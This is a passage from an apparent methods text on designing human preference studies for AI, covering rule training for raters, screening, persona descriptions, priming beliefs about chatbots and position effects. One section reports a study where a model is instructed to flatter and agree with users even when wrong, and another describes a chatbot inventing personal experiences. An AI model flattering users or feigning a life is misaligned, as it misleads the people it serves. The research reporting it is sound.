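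Most algorithms that learn from such choices assume partial return. If participants judge by regret and choose the goal path, the algorithm has to account for a preference for −3 points over −2, and may infer that participants dislike coins. Researchers usually respond by looking for a formula that describes people's choices better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to get people to answer the way the algorithm assumes.

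Someone who watches ten minutes of an AI agent's two-hour task may judge the agent by what it has finished or by how well placed it is to finish the rest. This distinction mostly disappears when participants judge a single chatbot response, because nothing comes after it.

#### Showing the numbers

All participants first learned how points were scored by driving the vehicle around practice maps. In the first experiment, 39 people saw each path's partial return next to it, 43 saw its regret, and a control group of 42 saw neither. The researchers didn't tell anyone to use these numbers. The participants, all Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, each judged 35 to 50 pairs of paths. Because of an error, they never saw the consent form, but the ethics board later allowed the researchers to use the data.

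People's choices matched partial return 48.6% of the time in the control group and 75.3% of the time in the group that saw it. For regret, the figures were 55.9% and 75.8%. Part of these differences may be due to the groups judging different mixes of pairs. Pairs in which one path ended early made up about 46% of the partial-return group's data, 41% of the regret group's and 21% of the control group's. The experiment is also only a proof of concept, since a developer who could calculate partial return or regret wouldn't need to ask people.

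#### Training people to use a rule

The next experiment had ten people in each group, now recruited through Prolific, another site for online studies. All three groups judged the same 500 pairs, with 50 pairs per person. The two trained groups went through a sequence that could serve as a template for teaching any rule:

1. They learned how to calculate the quantity, did so for several paths and got feedback.
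2. They compared six pairs with no guidance.
3. They read the rule and a detailed worked example.
4. They compared six more pairs, with an explanation of the right answer after each.
5. They read how *not* to choose. The partial-return group, for example, learned not to pick a path because the vehicle might score more later.
6. They compared a final six pairs with feedback.

The two rules agreed on some practice pairs and disagreed on others, and some pairs had tied partial returns. During the counted judgments, the trained groups saw a question about which path had the highest "score so far" or "biggest possible final score", while the control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" The results therefore combine the effects of the training and the different question.

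The share of choices that matched partial return was 53.7% in the control group and 75.5% in the trained group. For regret, the share rose only from 68.8% to 75.4%, because untrained people already judged mostly by regret.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then fitted a reward to the choices and checked whether a vehicle that maximised it would drive almost as well as possible. Training participants in regret improved these results, but training them in partial return made them worse. The researchers nevertheless state in their conclusion that all the training improved the learned rewards.

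The researchers attribute the failure to the pairs of paths. If both paths last three moves, adding 10 points to every move adds 30 to both paths and leaves the difference unchanged. The choices then can't show whether a move earns or loses points, and if the learned reward gives points for moving, the vehicle may never stop at the goal. Pairs in which one path reaches the goal early help to show whether moves earn or lose points. When the researchers added 50 such pairs, with answers calculated from the true points, the learned rewards improved for all three groups. This supports their explanation, but also means that better-trained participants can't make up for badly chosen pairs.

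#### Moving to a new task

In practice, a developer would have to train people on one task and collect preferences on another. So the researchers repeated the training with new groups of ten, then had them judge the paths of a spaceship in a world with different points. Training in partial return carried over to the spaceship task, raising matching choices from 60.0% to 86.3%. Training in regret had no measurable effect (72.9% without it and 72.6% with it).

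The researchers suggest that training left little to gain, since untrained people already matched regret 73% of the time and even people tested in the world they had trained in only reached 75%. They also suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second world wore people out. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), the regret group rated staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for the partial-return group. It also rated its own ability to work out the quantity lower, at 4.6 out of 7 against 6.0. But 2.4 is still close to "very easy", so exhaustion seems a weak explanation, and the limited room for improvement is at least as likely.

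Rewards learned from the regret group's choices improved anyway. With no measurable change in the choices, it is hard to know why.

#### Changing only the question

The cheapest change is to rewrite the question. Three groups of nine had the control group's ordinary training and differed only in what the page asked:

- "Which path do you prefer?" (control)
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (intended to encourage partial return)
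- "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (intended to encourage regret)

Asking about immediate outcomes raised the share of preferences that matched partial return from 54.8% to 65.2%, a statistically significant increase. Asking about decision-making had no significant effect on the share that matched regret, which was 69.9% in the control group and 68.7% with the new question.

A last experiment, with ten people per group, added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random tunnel elsewhere. Results now depended partly on luck, so a bad decision could turn out well, just as buying a lottery ticket may be a mistake even if the ticket wins. Regret reflects the decision, while a third quantity, the *change in expected return*, also includes luck. The researchers hoped that asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" would encourage people to judge by this third quantity. The question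 had no significant effect on their use of that quantity, but it significantly moved choices towards regret, which the researchers had not intended. The decision-making question again had no significant effect.

| What changed | Intended rule | People per group (changed/control) | Matches in control group | Matches after change | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers shown | Partial return | 39/42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
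| Numbers shown | Regret | 43/42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10/10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10/10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, then new world | Partial return | 10/10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Training, then new world | Regret | 10/10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| Question | Partial return | 9/9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| Question | Regret | 9/9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |
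| Question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10/10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | Better |
| Question, with tunnels | Regret | 10/10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

The researchers judged the last column by eye from graphs. Their significance tests treated every choice as independent evidence, although one person's 50 choices tend to resemble each other. This matters most for the wording experiments. If two of the nine people had taken "immediate outcomes" literally and always followed the rule, they alone would account for nearly all of the 10-point rise. Wording plausibly affects how people judge three-move paths on a grid, but the size of the effect is very uncertain, and the experiments didn't test it on text.

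The results show that it is hard to predict how a question's wording will affect people's answers. The researchers proposed several versions, ranked them and voted, but only one of the four comparisons showed a significant effect in the intended direction. A designer would do better to test two or three wordings on a small group and ask people afterwards how they decided.

### Clearer answers or the designer's answers

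Teaching participants a rule for choosing between outputs can make their answers easier for an algorithm to interpret. But it can also replace their judgment with the designer's, and then the study mostly measures how well they learned the rule.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they are not trying to change a person's underlying reward, meaning how good or bad the person considers each outcome. Their methods are meant to change only how the person turns that reward into choices. Someone who values both coins and reaching the goal still values both after the training, but now compares paths in the way the algorithm expects.

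They also consider whether the training simply taught people the points more thoroughly. If it had, a trained group's choices should have matched both rules better. The choices generally matched the taught rule best, so the training changed how people chose.

But the experiments can't show that the underlying reward stayed the same, because the researchers supplied it. They taught everyone that the goal was worth 50 points and removed people who didn't understand the rules. Participants had no views of their own about what a delivery vehicle on a grid should do, so the experiments couldn't test whether training changes such views.

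Even here, participants didn't entirely accept what they had learned. After the study, the researchers reminded them that the path the rule favoured was supposedly always the better one, and asked how often they agreed, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). Average agreement was 6.3 in the regret group but only 4.2 in the partial-return group. The partial-return group followed the rule in about three-quarters of its choices while often disagreeing with it, so someone who looked only at the data would mistake those choices for the participants' own preferences.

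Wedding toasts don't come with points that show which one is better. If a designer teaches participants that the better toast is the one that gets more laughs, people who already judge toasts that way will answer more consistently, and their preferences won't change. People who prefer a moving toast will either ignore the training or record a preference they don't have. Others may have no preference before the training and form one from it.

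A designer could test for this by training half of the participants and later letting everyone choose a toast for their own use, without mentioning the rule. If the trained half chooses funnier toasts, the training changed more than how people express their preferences. If both halves make similar choices, the reply looks much stronger.

Teaching participants a rule is appropriate when the developer wants them to apply it. When the developer wants participants' own views, practice should cover the buttons, the tie option and how to check a fact, and feedback should call one response correct only if the other is plainly broken or irrelevant.

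### Comprehension tests

After people finished judging, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave them a quiz about the grid world, with questions such as what happens when the vehicle runs into a sheep (it loses 50 points and the journey ends). In the training and wording experiments, they excluded everyone who scored below 3.5 out of 6. They also excluded anyone who had ever preferred a path that ended in a sheep to one that didn't, a choice that the last pair always offered.

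| Experiment | Group | People removed |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Control | 9 of 19 |
| Training | Partial return | 9 of 19 |
| Training | Regret | 1 of 11 |
| Question | Control | 11 of 20 |
| Question | Immediate outcomes | 9 of 18 |
| Question | Better decision-making | 13 of 22 |

Screening removed 52 of 109 people, which is why the wording groups had only nine people each. The researchers could not find a tenth person who passed screening for the decision-making group soon enough to rule out a change in the pool of available participants.

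Some of those removed surely hadn't understood the game. But a quiz can also penalise sensible answers. One question asked for the goal of the world, and only "to maximize profit" earned a full point. People who also ticked "to get to a specific location" got half a point, although the vehicle makes its profit by reaching the location. The researchers chose the cut-off by looking at the distribution of scores, trying to balance high standards against keeping enough data. Choosing it in advance would have removed any suspicion that it favoured a particular result.

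The uneven removals are a more serious problem. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but the regret group kept almost everyone and the control group lost nearly half. The regret group may have learned the rules by working out the best possible final score, or the gap may be partly luck. Either way, the study compares nearly all of one group with only the better-informed part of the other. This may have hidden part of the effect, since people who understand the game probably choose better paths without training, but in another study the same imbalance could produce an apparent effect where none exists.

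It is safer to test comprehension before assigning people to groups, using only material that everyone has seen. People who fail can reread the relevant instruction and try again. This costs less than recruiting replacements and avoids limiting the study to people who are good at quizzes. If a test has to come later, the designer should report how many people it removed from each group and give the results with and without them.

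### Qualification and checks during the task

Many studies admit only people with a good record. The Mechanical Turk workers in the first grid experiment needed an approval rating of at least 99% and 100 completed studies. A high rating means that earlier clients accepted someone's work, but that person may still misunderstand this task.

A qualification test checks that directly, but a short one misclassifies many participants. Suppose each item has two options and a careful participant gets 85% of the items right.

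| Pass mark | Random clickers who pass | Careful participants who fail |
|---|---|---|
| 8 out of 10 | 5.5% | 18% |
| 15 out of 20 | 2.1% | 6.7% |

The ten-item test wrongly rejects almost a fifth of careful participants. With twenty items and a slightly lower pass mark, the test rejects fewer careful people and passes fewer careless ones, but it takes perhaps ten more minutes per person.

These figures assume that every item has a right answer, whereas OpenAI's test measured whether applicants agreed with its researchers. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a study whose researchers agreed with one another on only 60% of a small set of items. If that is typical, many of a designer's colleagues would fall short of OpenAI's 75% threshold.

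Checks during the task are meant to catch people who stop reading. Kaufmann and colleagues describe this as *satisficing*, giving quick, easy answers instead of thinking. One form is *straightlining*, in which someone keeps choosing the same option whatever the page shows. It is easy to detect in a long study, but with only five pairs, about 6% of people who are equally likely to pick left or right on each pair will pick the same side every time by chance.

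A common screening check is a pair with one obviously bad response. If careful participants misclick 1% of the time, a rule that removes people for a single failure would remove 1% of them with one check and almost 10% with ten. Requiring two failures out of ten would remove only about 0.4%. An undo button would also reduce these mistaken removals and make the ordinary judgments more accurate.

Passing every check shows only that a participant paid attention to the checks, and even attentive participants can contradict themselves on pairs with no obvious answer.

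### Automated answers

Most of these checks were designed to catch careless people and simple programs. A program that clicks at random will usually fail a comprehension quiz. But a language model that reads the page can answer questions about the rules and reject a response that was written for a different prompt, and so can a person who pastes everything into a chatbot. Passing a quiz is therefore weak evidence that a person made the judgments.

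High agreement among participants doesn't rule out chatbot use. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, language models mostly agreed with each other more than students did, so participants who all consult chatbots may make the data look more reliable even though it records the chatbots' choices. If 20% of participants submit the choices of a chatbot that picks the longer response 80% of the time, and everyone else is split evenly, the longer response wins 56% of comparisons.

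A chatbot's choice is not a good substitute for the participant's own. He and colleagues had a language model guess individual annotators' judgments with and without examples of each person's earlier ones. The examples improved accuracy by up to 9.9 percentage points, and those that included the person's spoken explanations helped most.

Their interface also recorded mouse movements, clicks, scrolling, selected text and pauses, which took participants no extra time. A designer could use this record to find people who answer before the second response has scrolled into view. It is less useful for proving that someone used a chatbot. Participants who select text may be copying it, but some people highlight lines as they read. If the mouse never moves, a program may be answering, or the participant may be using a keyboard or screen reader to navigate. Automatically removing people for these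 patterns would exclude some disabled participants, whose experience of long or badly formatted answers may be especially useful to the developer.

Recruiting people the developer knows, as He and colleagues did, largely prevents fake accounts, but staff can use chatbots too. A replay with a spoken explanation is harder to fake, because the participant has to account for what they did on the page. This takes about five minutes per pair, which is too long for every judgment, but asking each participant to explain two randomly chosen pairs would take only about ten minutes. Researchers should talk to a participant who gives a poor explanation before excluding them, since some people choose carefully and explain badly.

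Designers can also give participants less reason to cheat. Someone paid per judgment earns more by pasting pairs into a chatbot, and someone who doesn't understand medical answers may do it to avoid guessing. Paying for a reasonable amount of time and providing a "can't judge" button would reduce both temptations. The instructions should state whether participants may use a chatbot to check facts, because otherwise a conscientious participant may do so and be removed from the study.

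## Describing a persona to participants or a role for the AI

Researchers use the word "persona" for different things. Before showing participants two wedding toasts, a researcher might tell them, "You are Margaret, 73, the bride's grandmother." With this persona description, participants are meant to report Margaret's preference instead of their own. Or the researcher might tell them that a warm and witty assistant wrote the toasts. With this AI role description, participants still give their own preference, but they may expect something different from the toasts. Some researchers also use "persona" for hidden instructions to the model, which change the toasts themselves.

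### Judging as someone else

In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) wanted to test how well models adapt to different people without recruiting them each time. They invented 1,586 Americans, taking some attributes from individual census records, generating others statistically and having GPT-4 fill in the rest. These include a 73-year-old retired manager, born in the Philippines, who votes Democrat, gardens and talks with her hands, and a ten-year-old girl who hums while concentrating.

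GPT-4 then answered questions from PRISM, mostly controversial ones, without seeing a persona. It rewrote each answer to suit a persona, and the dataset records the rewritten answer as the one that persona prefers. When GPT-4 played the personas and chose between the two answers, it picked the rewritten one 96% of the time.

To check this against human judgment, the researchers recruited 80 people through Prolific and assigned each of them one of 20 personas, with four people per persona. Participants answered ten questions. The researchers instructed them to put themselves into the persona's mindset, choose the answer that person would prefer, and explain why. The researchers took the majority answer of three participants per persona and kept the fourth as a spare.

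Kappa between these participants and GPT-4 was mostly 0.6 to 0.8, which is high for this kind of work. Castricato and colleagues conclude that models playing personas can replace human participants in such tests. They also contradict themselves about which models did best, first praising GPT-4's agreement with people and then ranking Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large above it. Each persona had only ten questions, so if chance agreement is 50%, kappas of 0.6 and 0.8 differ by just one answer, eight matches rather than nine.

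### Why agreement between imitators proves little

The researchers didn't ask any real people who fit the descriptions, so their kappa measures whether participants and GPT-4 imagine a persona in the same way. They could agree because they share a stereotype.

Suppose that 60% of real grandmothers prefer a moving toast and 40% prefer a funny one. Four participants imitating Margaret all choose the moving toast because they assume that grandmothers like moving toasts, and GPT-4 chooses it too. They agree perfectly, but their choice is wrong for 40% of grandmothers, and the moving toast gets a win rate of 100% when it should be 60%.

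Even a participant who knows the true split and wants to guess right as often as possible should pick the moving toast for every grandmother, because that is the best guess about each one. The minority then disappears from the data, although everyone has done the task well.

Participants could also have matched GPT-4 by choosing the shorter answer. The published rewriting prompts describe the persona as preferring short answers and require GPT-4 to make the new answer shorter than the original. If the human study used these prompts, the "right" answer was nearly always the shorter one. Suppose participants picked it 90% of the time because they themselves like short answers, and GPT-4 picked it 96% of the time. With the answers in random order, the two would agree on about 87% of pairs, for a kappa of 0.74. That is in the middle of the reported range, and participants wouldn't have needed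 to consider the persona to reach it.

A designer can test whether a persona description affects participants' choices by giving some of them the wrong persona, or none. If they agree with GPT-4 as often as participants given the right persona, the description has no effect.

### Descriptions that include the preferences

Many people choose a model by trying it on their own tasks and seeing how they like the results, which is often called vibe-testing. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 mostly technical volunteers, 82% of whom had done this. The researchers then tried to automate vibe-testing for coding. They described four users, from a beginner student to an advanced developer, and had a model rewrite coding problems to suit each one. AI judges then compared two models' answers from that user's point of view.

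The AI judges' preferences varied greatly with the user they were judging for. On one set of coding problems in their original wording, GPT-5.1 beat the smaller GPT-OSS-20B in 3% of comparisons for the beginner and 91% for the advanced developer. When the researchers rewrote the problems for each user, GPT-5.1 won 77% for the beginner and 58% for the advanced developer. A developer who compared these models through an assigned persona could therefore reverse the result by changing the persona or the prompt, so the persona's accuracy matters a great deal.

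To check the AI judges, the researchers asked six graduate students to compare answers on behalf of the beginner or the advanced developer. Each student judged 12 pairs on seven criteria, which took about an hour. On problems in their original wording, the students agreed with each other 94% of the time (kappa 0.80) and with the AI judges 89% of the time (kappa 0.78). Agreement was lower on the rewritten problems, and Itzhak and colleagues call those results inconclusive. Only 8 of the 32 comparisons used rewritten problems, and their answers were longer and harder to judge.

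The high figures come from fairly easy items. The researchers left out long answers and pairs on which the AI judges didn't reach a minimum consensus, so disagreement was less likely.

The researchers also wrote each user's preferences into the description. If the description of a beginner includes a preference for clear explanations, a participant who picks the clearer answer is applying a rubric, and high agreement shows that the rubric is easy to apply. Only real beginners can tell us whether the description matches what they want.

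### Imitators compared with the real user

In one study, the person being imitated was real and had already given an answer. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025) had 39 online workers chat with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 for about ten turns per conversation. The workers described an emotional experience in half of the 314 conversations and asked about a topic, such as the piano, in the other half. They then rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on several questions, including how much they liked it and how similar the chatbot's style was to their own.

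The researchers then gave 96 of these conversations to other workers, three per conversation, and told them to judge as if they were the users. These workers had the setting and the full text of the conversation, but no description of the user.

| Question | Correlation, emotional conversations | Correlation, topic conversations |
|---|---|---|
| How much the user liked the conversation | 0.14 | 0.35 |
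| Similarity of style | −0.28 | 0.01 |
| Empathy (emotional) or engagement (topic) | 0.27 | 0.14 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the third parties' average ratings put the conversations in the same order as the users' own ratings, and a correlation of 0 would mean that the two were unrelated. In the table, only the correlation of 0.35 was statistically significant. In one conversation about moving house, the user gave the lowest possible rating for preference, while the third parties' average was 3.67.

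The small number of conversations makes the estimates imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals for preference run from roughly −0.14 to 0.40 for emotional conversations and from 0.07 to 0.58 for topic ones. The third parties also disagreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for several judges and for rating scales, was below 0.25 on every question. If we take 0.25 as the reliability of one person's rating, the average of three has a reliability of

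3 × 0.25 / (1 + 2 × 0.25) = 0.5

and its correlation with anything else should not exceed about √0.5, or 0.71. Noise of that size would not explain a correlation of 0.14, but alpha may have been far lower than 0.25.

Numaya and colleagues think that users and third parties noticed different things. In a conversation about taxes, the user started out formally but gradually became more casual, like the chatbot, which said things like "huh". The user rated similarity of style 2, perhaps because they had been the one to adapt. The third parties, who could see that the styles ended up alike, gave it 4.33 on average. Users' ratings of style and preference were closely related (0.75 and 0.67 in the two settings), so the third parties may have missed something that mattered to users. But users who enjoyed a conversation may also rate everything about it highly, just as Hosking and colleagues' workers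 rated everything about bad answers low.

The study can't show whether telling third parties to judge as the user helped, because it had no comparison group of third parties who gave their own opinions. It does show that people can read an entire conversation and still judge poorly how much the user liked it. A participant given a list of demographic facts has much less information than that.

This also matters for ordinary preference data, because participants often judge answers to prompts that someone else wrote. It hardly matters who judges a conversion from miles to kilometres, but when someone asks for comfort, it would be better to have that person choose the answer, as Bai and colleagues' chat page did.

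### Stereotypes and lost detail

No description covers everything that affects a choice. Participants can't tell from Margaret's age and relationship to the bride whether she likes jokes about the groom. They have to guess from their idea of what grandmothers are like or from their own taste, so their answers reflect stereotypes or their own preferences more than Margaret's.

Adding more facts to a persona may not help. Castricato and colleagues used personas with up to 33 attributes, including ancestry, health insurance and military service. When they asked models to write answers for a persona, the models did best if they first summarised the parts of the description relevant to the question. These summaries most often left out age and lifestyle. People may find a fact like age harder to ignore, because it immediately brings a type of person to mind. It would probably be more useful to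 say that Margaret is hard of hearing and has met the groom twice.

Castricato and colleagues warn that synthetic personas can perpetuate stereotypes, and that models may be worse at playing people from marginalised groups. They didn't measure either problem. Doing so would require comparing the answers given in persona with answers from members of those groups. The risk is greatest when a developer trains a model on choices made in persona. If participants playing older people assume that older people want simple answers, a model trained on their choices will tend to simplify its answers for older users, including those who want technical detail.

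### When an assigned persona makes sense

Assigned personas work well when the description gives participants enough information to judge the answer. If a user has told a chatbot that they are vegetarian and allergic to nuts, anyone can see that a recipe for chicken satay is a bad answer. Participants can check the answer against the stated needs without guessing the user's taste. For the same reason, a developer can reasonably invent a target user and have participants judge how well a product serves that user, as long as nobody presents the result as what such users prefer.

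Predictions may also be the best available evidence when the people in question, such as very young children or people in an emergency, can't take part. A paediatric nurse will probably predict a sick child's reaction better than a random online worker. The developer should still call the results predictions.

Otherwise, it is usually better to ask people who fit the persona than to ask participants to play it. Having 80 people play 20 invented characters takes as many participants as having 80 people answer for themselves, though recruiting people who fit a narrow description costs more.

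A developer who needs personas can test them on a small scale. For example, 30 real grandmothers could each judge the same 20 pairs of toasts for themselves. Other participants would then judge the same pairs, some as a described grandmother and others by their own taste. If the imitators match the real grandmothers' choices no better than the people using their own taste, the description didn't help. Without that second group, a 65% match could look like successful imitation when it only reflects how often people agree about toasts, whoever they are.

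### What people believe about the AI

Descriptions of the AI can change how people rate it even when the AI stays the same. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues, 2023), 160 people talked to a GPT-3-based chatbot, which MIT News describes as an agent for mental health support. Each participant first read that the chatbot had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. After the conversation, they rated it from 1 to 7.

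| Statement | Told "no motives" | Told "manipulative" | Told "caring" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is trustworthy | 4.59 | 3.81 | 5.13 |
| The agent is empathetic | 4.15 | 3.88 | 5.24 |
| It was effective in giving mental health advice | 3.65 | 3.58 | 4.52 |
| You want to talk to it again | 3.63 | 3.48 | 4.52 |
| It was generally helpful | 4.24 | 4.50 | 4.96 |

The caring group rated its trust in the chatbot 1.3 points higher than the manipulative group did, a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for a short statement. On the other questions in the table, people told that the chatbot was manipulative gave ratings close to those of people told it had no motives. The differences in general helpfulness weren't statistically significant (p = 0.13). That is mildly reassuring for developers, who mostly ask about helpfulness, although the caring group also gave the highest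 helpfulness rating.

The researchers repeated the experiment with another 150 people, using ELIZA, a much simpler chatbot that follows fixed rules. Average trust was about 2 out of 7 in every group, with no significant difference between groups. One explanation is that a description can't make up for obviously bad answers. Most people may also have rated ELIZA so low that a description could hardly lower their ratings further.

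Pataranutaporn and colleagues also asked participants what they thought the chatbot's motives were, and grouped the ratings by their answers. With GPT-3, people who saw caring motives rated trust at 5.17, and those who saw manipulative ones rated it at 2.38. This gap doesn't show how much belief affected trust, because participants formed these beliefs after the conversation. Someone who got good advice may have decided for that reason that the chatbot cared. The researchers assigned the statements at random, so only the comparison by assigned statement shows what effect the statements had.

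Beliefs may also affect the conversation itself. When people came to see GPT-3 as manipulative, both their messages and the chatbot's became more negative over the conversation. Here too, a bad conversation could have caused the belief. Still, a suspicious participant may well write colder messages and get colder replies, so participants who use the same model may not see the same outputs.

Part of the effect should disappear when participants choose between two outputs. If a kind description adds the same amount to both outputs' scores, the Bradley–Terry probabilities don't change. But a description affects choices if it changes what people want from an answer. If the page introduces the toast writer as a stand-up comedian, participants may forgive a rude joke and choose the rude toast over a polite one more often. The experiment used only ratings, so it can't show how large the effects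 on choices are.

### Changing the description and the behaviour together

Products usually change their description and their behaviour at the same time, and so do some experiments. In Oh, Jung and colleagues (2026), *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport*, 210 people discussed a career worry with GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned them to three versions of the chatbot, with 70 people each:

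- an ordinary chatbot
- a chatbot that could add brief, general remarks about itself, such as that it had felt the same way
- a chatbot with a fictional life story that matched the participant's worry

For the chatbot with a life story, the participant had a short preliminary chat, then read profiles of five characters the system had written and picked one. A computer science student worried about finding work might choose a 26-year-old graduate who had struggled to get into AI research. The chatbot then talked as that character and described experiences it had never had.

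After removing people who failed an attention check or went off topic, the researchers analysed 170 responses. Participants felt the most rapport with the character they had chosen, especially on questions about personal relevance. They also found it more engaging than the other chatbots, though they rated the overall user experience only modestly better. The chatbot's general remarks about itself made little difference to how people rated it.

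There are at least three possible reasons for the character's success: participants had read a profile, they had chosen it themselves, and the chatbot then told relevant stories. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that having a choice may have raised the ratings. There is also some evidence in the logs that the stories mattered. An AI rater found that participants in the group with characters made a deep personal disclosure after 62% of the chatbot's own deep disclosures and after 25% of its other messages. But this is a correlation within conversations, and an emotional topic could have prompted disclosures from both sides. To separate the explanations, the researchers would need one group whose chatbot told the stories without a profile, and another that received a profile without choosing it.

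### Changing only the behaviour

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, changed the chatbot's behaviour but not its description. They gave GPT-5.4-mini one of three hidden instructions, or none, and told every participant only that they would use an AI assistant. The "objective" version was supposed to put accuracy first and disagree when appropriate. The mildly sycophantic version was supposed to flatter and agree with the user, and the more sycophantic version was supposed to do this even when the user was wrong.

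In automated tests, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers. After the challenges, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the version without instructions 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic one 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

Two hundred people then discussed three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of the four versions. They liked the objective version least. On five-point scales for respect, satisfaction and trust, they rated it 0.78, 0.64 and 0.52 points lower than the version without instructions, after statistical adjustment. They didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the version without instructions, perhaps because that version was already agreeable. In another automatic test, the version without instructions sided with the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time.

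In a second study, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions. An AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. Someone who judged the versions only by how much people approved of them in the first study would have rejected the most accurate one, although its feedback was apparently no less useful.

Since the description stayed the same, the behaviour must have caused the lower ratings. However, the objective version was also instructed to skip unnecessary praise and keep its answers brief, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that people may have disliked its tone more than its disagreement. A change in style does not always affect trust, though. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) compared eight chatbot personalities, expressed through wording, and found no statistically significant difference in perceived trust (p = 0.06).

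### Crossing the description with the behaviour

Someone who has read that an assistant points out weak arguments may mind less when it does. To find out, a designer needs to combine each description with each behaviour and randomly assign participants to the combinations. This is a crossed design. In a simple version, half of the participants use an ordinary assistant and half use a critical one. Within each half, some read that the assistant may challenge their reasoning, and the rest get no description. The satisfaction ratings might look like this (the numbers are invented):

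| | Ordinary assistant | Critical assistant | Effect of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No description | 4.4 | 3.8 | −0.6 |
| "May challenge your reasoning" | 4.3 | 4.2 | −0.1 |
| Effect of description | −0.1 | +0.4 | |

Critical behaviour lowers the score by 0.6 points without a description, but by only 0.1 with one. The 0.5-point difference is the interaction, which measures how much the description changes the effect of the behaviour. A developer who compared only the old product (ordinary, no description) with the new one (critical, with a description) would see a drop of 0.2 points. They might conclude that criticism hardly bothers people, when it bothers them quite a lot unless they expect it.

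One feature of a chatbot can change the effect of another. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, people perceived the least risk from chatbots that combined rational reasoning with an optimistic attitude, and the most from those that combined it with a pessimistic one. Testing rational reasoning with only one of these attitudes would have given misleading results about its effect.

A group that reads no description of the AI is essential. Everyone in Pataranutaporn and colleagues' experiment read a statement about the AI, and even "no motives" is a claim that some people may find reassuring and others cold. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the caring statement made people more trusting than they would have been with no statement. People who get no description still have beliefs about AI, but these are the beliefs they would bring to an ordinary product. A designer who worries that reading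 any text affects people can add a group that reads equally long instructions for using the page.

Crossed designs need many participants. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, detecting a difference of 0.5 points between two groups at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power takes about 63 people in each, or 126 in all. Detecting an interaction of 0.5 points takes about 126 people in each of four groups, because the estimate combines the random error of four averages. That is just over 500 people in all, so Naveed and Fain's 200 participants would have been too few.

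Choices between outputs can use the same design. Everyone sees the same pair of answers, one ordinary and one critical, but only some participants read the description. If participants choose the critical answer 40% of the time without the description and 55% of the time with it, about 170 independent judgments per group are enough to detect the change. This is cheaper because each participant sees both behaviours.

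If participants write their own prompts, reading a description first may change what they ask for, and therefore what the AI produces. The designer can prevent this by showing the description only after participants have written their request, together with the two outputs. Another solution is to have everyone read the same finished conversation, but then participants are third parties, and Numaya and colleagues' results suggest that third parties may judge quite differently from users. In longer live conversations, the description will influence what people write at every turn. The designer can then measure its total effect, but not how much of that effect comes from changed opinions and how much from changed conversations.

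To check whether participants noticed and believed the description, the designer can ask them after the ratings what they thought the AI was meant to do. The main analysis should still use the assigned groups, because participants' beliefs at the end depend partly on how the AI behaved.

Crossing also means that some participants will read a description that doesn't match the AI's behaviour. Telling them that a harmless chatbot is manipulative is deception, which requires ethical review and an explanation afterwards. A designer can often avoid this by choosing a description that is true of every version. For example, saying that the AI may challenge someone's reasoning is also true of an ordinary assistant, though it does so less often.

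A developer who isn't interested in the effects of descriptions still has to tell participants something about the AI. If the results are meant to apply to a product, the safest choice is to give every participant the description that the product's users will see. Public comparison sites instead hide the models' names until people have voted.

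## Showing the outputs: order, layout, length and formatting

Even after hiding the models' names, a designer still has to choose which response goes on the left, how much space the responses get and how they appear. Participants may not notice how these choices affect their answers, so the designer usually has to test different versions of the page to find out.

### Left or right, first or second

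Participants may favour the response they read first because it sets their standard for the other, or the one they read last because they remember it better. In HelpSteer2-Preference, participants preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%.

Most of the gap came from weak preferences. Participants called the second response "slightly better" in 18.5% of tasks and the first in 14.8%. A position effect should produce this pattern, because people with a clear favourite are hard to sway. But Wang and colleagues could not rule out that stronger models had written more of the second responses. The second response also received the higher helpfulness rating in 39.3% of tasks, and the first in 33.9%, which is consistent with either explanation.

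Suppose that the whole gap is a position effect. Splitting the tasks without a winner evenly gives the second position 52.55% and the first 47.45%. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the second position is then worth

ln(52.55 / 47.45) ≈ 0.10

Suppose participants would choose system A over system B 60% of the time if position had no effect. A's score is then 0.41 higher than B's. Position raises this difference to 0.51 when A comes second and lowers it to 0.30 when A comes first.

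| Position of A's response | Share of participants who choose A |
|---|---|
| Always second | 62.4% |
| Always first | 57.5% |
| Second half the time (counterbalanced) | 60.0% |

Random placement works almost as well as exact counterbalancing. If chance puts A second in 60 of 100 comparisons instead of 50, A's expected win rate rises by only about half a percentage point.

Counterbalancing is less exact when the position effect is large. If the favoured position were worth 1 point instead of 0.10, A would win 80.3% of comparisons there and 35.6% in the other position. The average is 57.9%, so A still comes out ahead, but its lead looks smaller than it is. An analyst can correct for this by adding a position term, d, to the formula:

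P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + d))

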